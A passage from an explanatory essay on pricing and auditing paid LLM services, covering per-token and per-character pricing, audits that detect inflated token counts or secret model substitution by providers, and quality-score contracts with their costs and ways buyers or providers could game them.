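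With two models, the share also has to be large enough for the provider to choose the better one. Suppose a small model can reach an accuracy of 50 and has a τ of 0.04, while a large one can reach 80 and has a τ of 0.09. If the large model were the only one, the best share would be 30 per cent. But at 30 per cent the provider earns more with the small model, so the buyer keeps 30.3. The provider switches to the large model at just under 36 per cent. At 36 per cent, accuracy rises to 60 and the buyer keeps 38.4.

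This contract fails as easily as the bonus of 62.5 did when high effort cost 26 instead of 25. If the large model's tokens cost 11 per cent more than the buyer thinks, the provider will use that model only for a share of about 43 per cent or more. At 36 per cent it returns to the small model, and the buyer keeps 28.4. Sreenivas and Larson assume that the buyer knows the costs because their provider uses publicly available models. A buyer who doesn't know them would have to offer a share high enough for the provider to use the large model at the highest cost she considers possible.

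The researchers fitted the accuracy curves to six pairs of open models on two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of exam questions in many subjects. They then ran a simulation whose outcomes follow those curves. In it, two learning algorithms played the buyer and the provider, each trying different choices and keeping those that paid well. The algorithms settled close to the contract and the response that the theory predicts, so in this simulation both sides could find the contract by trial and error.

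### Changing the unit of price, or auditing the seller

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a smaller change, charging by the character. If a price is a sum over tokens and the provider must never gain by splitting a text differently, then every way of splitting the text must have the same price, including the one in which each character is its own token. The price must therefore be a sum over characters.

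A provider can charge per character and keep the same average profit by setting the price to its token price times the average number of tokens per character. Its profit on individual answers would vary, because some texts need more tokens per character than others. In the experiment, a provider with a 20 per cent margin made money on 92.4 per cent of answers. Most of the losses were on answers in languages other than English, which could tempt a provider to serve those users badly.

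Charging by the character removes only the incentive to misreport tokens. The provider can still pad its answers or run a cheaper model.

An auditor could instead check the reported tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describe a test that works like a series of bets. The auditor sends a request and estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write the returned text. Her stake starts at 1, grows when the provider reports more tokens than this estimate, and shrinks when it reports fewer. She flags the provider if the stake ever exceeds 20, which has at most a 5 per cent chance of happening when the provider is honest. In experiments with several ways of cheating, the test caught the provider within about 70 answers. But the auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which companies with secret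 models are reluctant to reveal.

It is harder to detect a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies reports that when it adjusted two earlier tests to tolerate the settings that honest providers use, they never detected a provider that diverted 10 per cent of 200 requests. Its own test scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A legitimate difference in settings, such as the level of randomness, shifts all the scores together, so the test corrects for a common shift and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising.

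The test flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9 per cent of the time. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected a 10 per cent diversion at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It never detected the diversion in the worst case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size, but that substitute probably saves the provider little. The auditor needs the model's weights, so a customer cannot run this test on GPT-5 or any other model whose weights are secret.

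| Arrangement | Does it discourage cheaper models? | Does it discourage inflated token counts? | What the buyer or auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token | No | No | Nothing |
| Price per character | No | Yes, but not padding | Nothing |
| Audit of the model | Yes, if a penalty follows | No | The weights or a trusted copy of the model |
| Audit of token counts | No | Yes, if a penalty follows | Token probabilities |
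| Pay by quality score | Yes, if scores separate the models | Yes | Score distributions, b and an honest score |

Paying by score handles partial substitution better than audits do. A contract that deters each alternative also deters any random mixture of them, so the provider would not profit from sending 5 per cent of requests to another model. The provider might still send easy requests to a small model that handles them as well as a large one, but this does not harm a buyer who cares only about the score.

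Buyers could also combine the two approaches, because an audit is a hypothesis test and can therefore define a contract. Zhang and colleagues checked their fingerprinting tool on six endpoints they set up themselves. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 per cent of the time and missed substitutions 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a buyer pays a sum B whenever an endpoint passes, and a provider saves b by substituting on all the requests that the audit covers. An honest provider collects B 97 per cent of the time and a cheat 5 per cent, so B has to be at least b/0.92 to deter substitution. The buyer then expects to pay about 1.05 times b, compared with 10.5 times b on MT-Bench.

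This arrangement would be cheap if the provider could not tell an audit from ordinary use. A fingerprinting tool sends unusual questions, and a provider that recognised them could use the advertised model only for those. Bruckner's questions are harder to recognise because they resemble ordinary ones.

### Who sets the bound, and who keeps the score?

A buyer of text may find it easier to set b than most principals do. A reseller that can buy the advertised model at its list price never has to pay more than that to serve it, and no alternative has a negative cost, so the list price is a safe value for b. If the seller is the company that makes the model, the list price is safe only if the company does not sell at a loss. Estimates based on electricity, like those in the 2024 experiment, are likely to be too low because, as Artola Velasco and colleagues point out, providers also have to maintain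 hardware.

The contract can be expensive even with a safe b. In the examples where the buyer pays for individual results, she pays 7 to 11 times what the work costs because the models are hard to tell apart. She might accept this when a good answer is worth dollars and costs a fraction of a cent to produce, but not for bulk work with thin margins.

Most of this expense comes from limited liability, which is a questionable assumption in this market. Saig and colleagues adopt it because money normally flows from buyer to provider, but the provider is often much richer than its customer and could afford a penalty. With penalties, the buyer in the single-bug example could pay 964 for a fix and collect 1,390 for a failure. The gap is still 2,355, but her expected payment falls from 1,531 to the provider's cost of 140.

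The provider would bear a lot of risk on a single answer, but much less risk per answer over many. Under the MT-Bench contract that pays only for the top score, the payment has an average of 4.82 and a standard deviation of 5.98. Over 10,000 independently scored answers, the standard deviation of the average payment is 0.06. Averaging over many answers does not reduce the risk from an error that affects every score, such as a judge's bias against the provider's style.

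Scores can also be gamed, because the provider controls more than the choice of model. Suppose the provider in the AlpacaEval example tells GPT-4o to keep every answer under 250 characters, and these answers win as often as its short answers do now. Every answer then qualifies for inspection and a possible payment of 47 cents. The provider's profit rises from about 4.6 to 21 cents per answer, and the buyer, who now pays for an inspection every time, keeps about 40 cents instead of a dollar. The contract fails because the buyer's list of possible actions did not include this one, the danger that Carroll's model guards against. Unit tests for code are harder to game than length or a judge's taste, as long as the provider cannot see them in advance.

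The buyer can also cheat. When a short answer arrives, the adaptive contract requires her to spend 30 cents on an inspection and pay another 47 cents if the answer is good. She saves about 52 cents on average if she skips the inspection and reports a bad answer. A provider that expects this will not run the expensive model. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to inspect is hard to enforce, but their model assumes that the buyer pays honestly according to what she finds.

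An independent scorer would solve this problem at some cost. The buyer would also have no reason to lie if she always paid the maximum, with whatever the provider had not earned going to a third party. This rule would raise her cost per million tokens from 5.48 to 6.63 with the three-level MT-Bench contract, and from 4.82 to 12.2 with the contract that pays only for the top score. The contract with the smallest maximum payment therefore suits a buyer whom the provider does not trust.

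None of these studies names a provider whose price depends on a quality score, though such providers may exist. Saig and colleagues describe pay per token as the most common arrangement. The closest thing they mention to a results-based price is free regeneration, where a dissatisfied user can ask for another answer at no charge and so pays only for one that is good enough.

Free regeneration makes the provider pay for bad answers, but it does not necessarily lead the provider to use the better model. Given the SWE-bench costs and success rates, each bug fixed costs about 216 (140/0.65) with GPT-5 and about 30 with GPT-5 mini. A provider that retries until the customer is satisfied would therefore use GPT-5 mini. That may suit a customer who can recognise a good answer and doesn't mind waiting, but it does not help one who wants the best model because she can't judge the answer herself.
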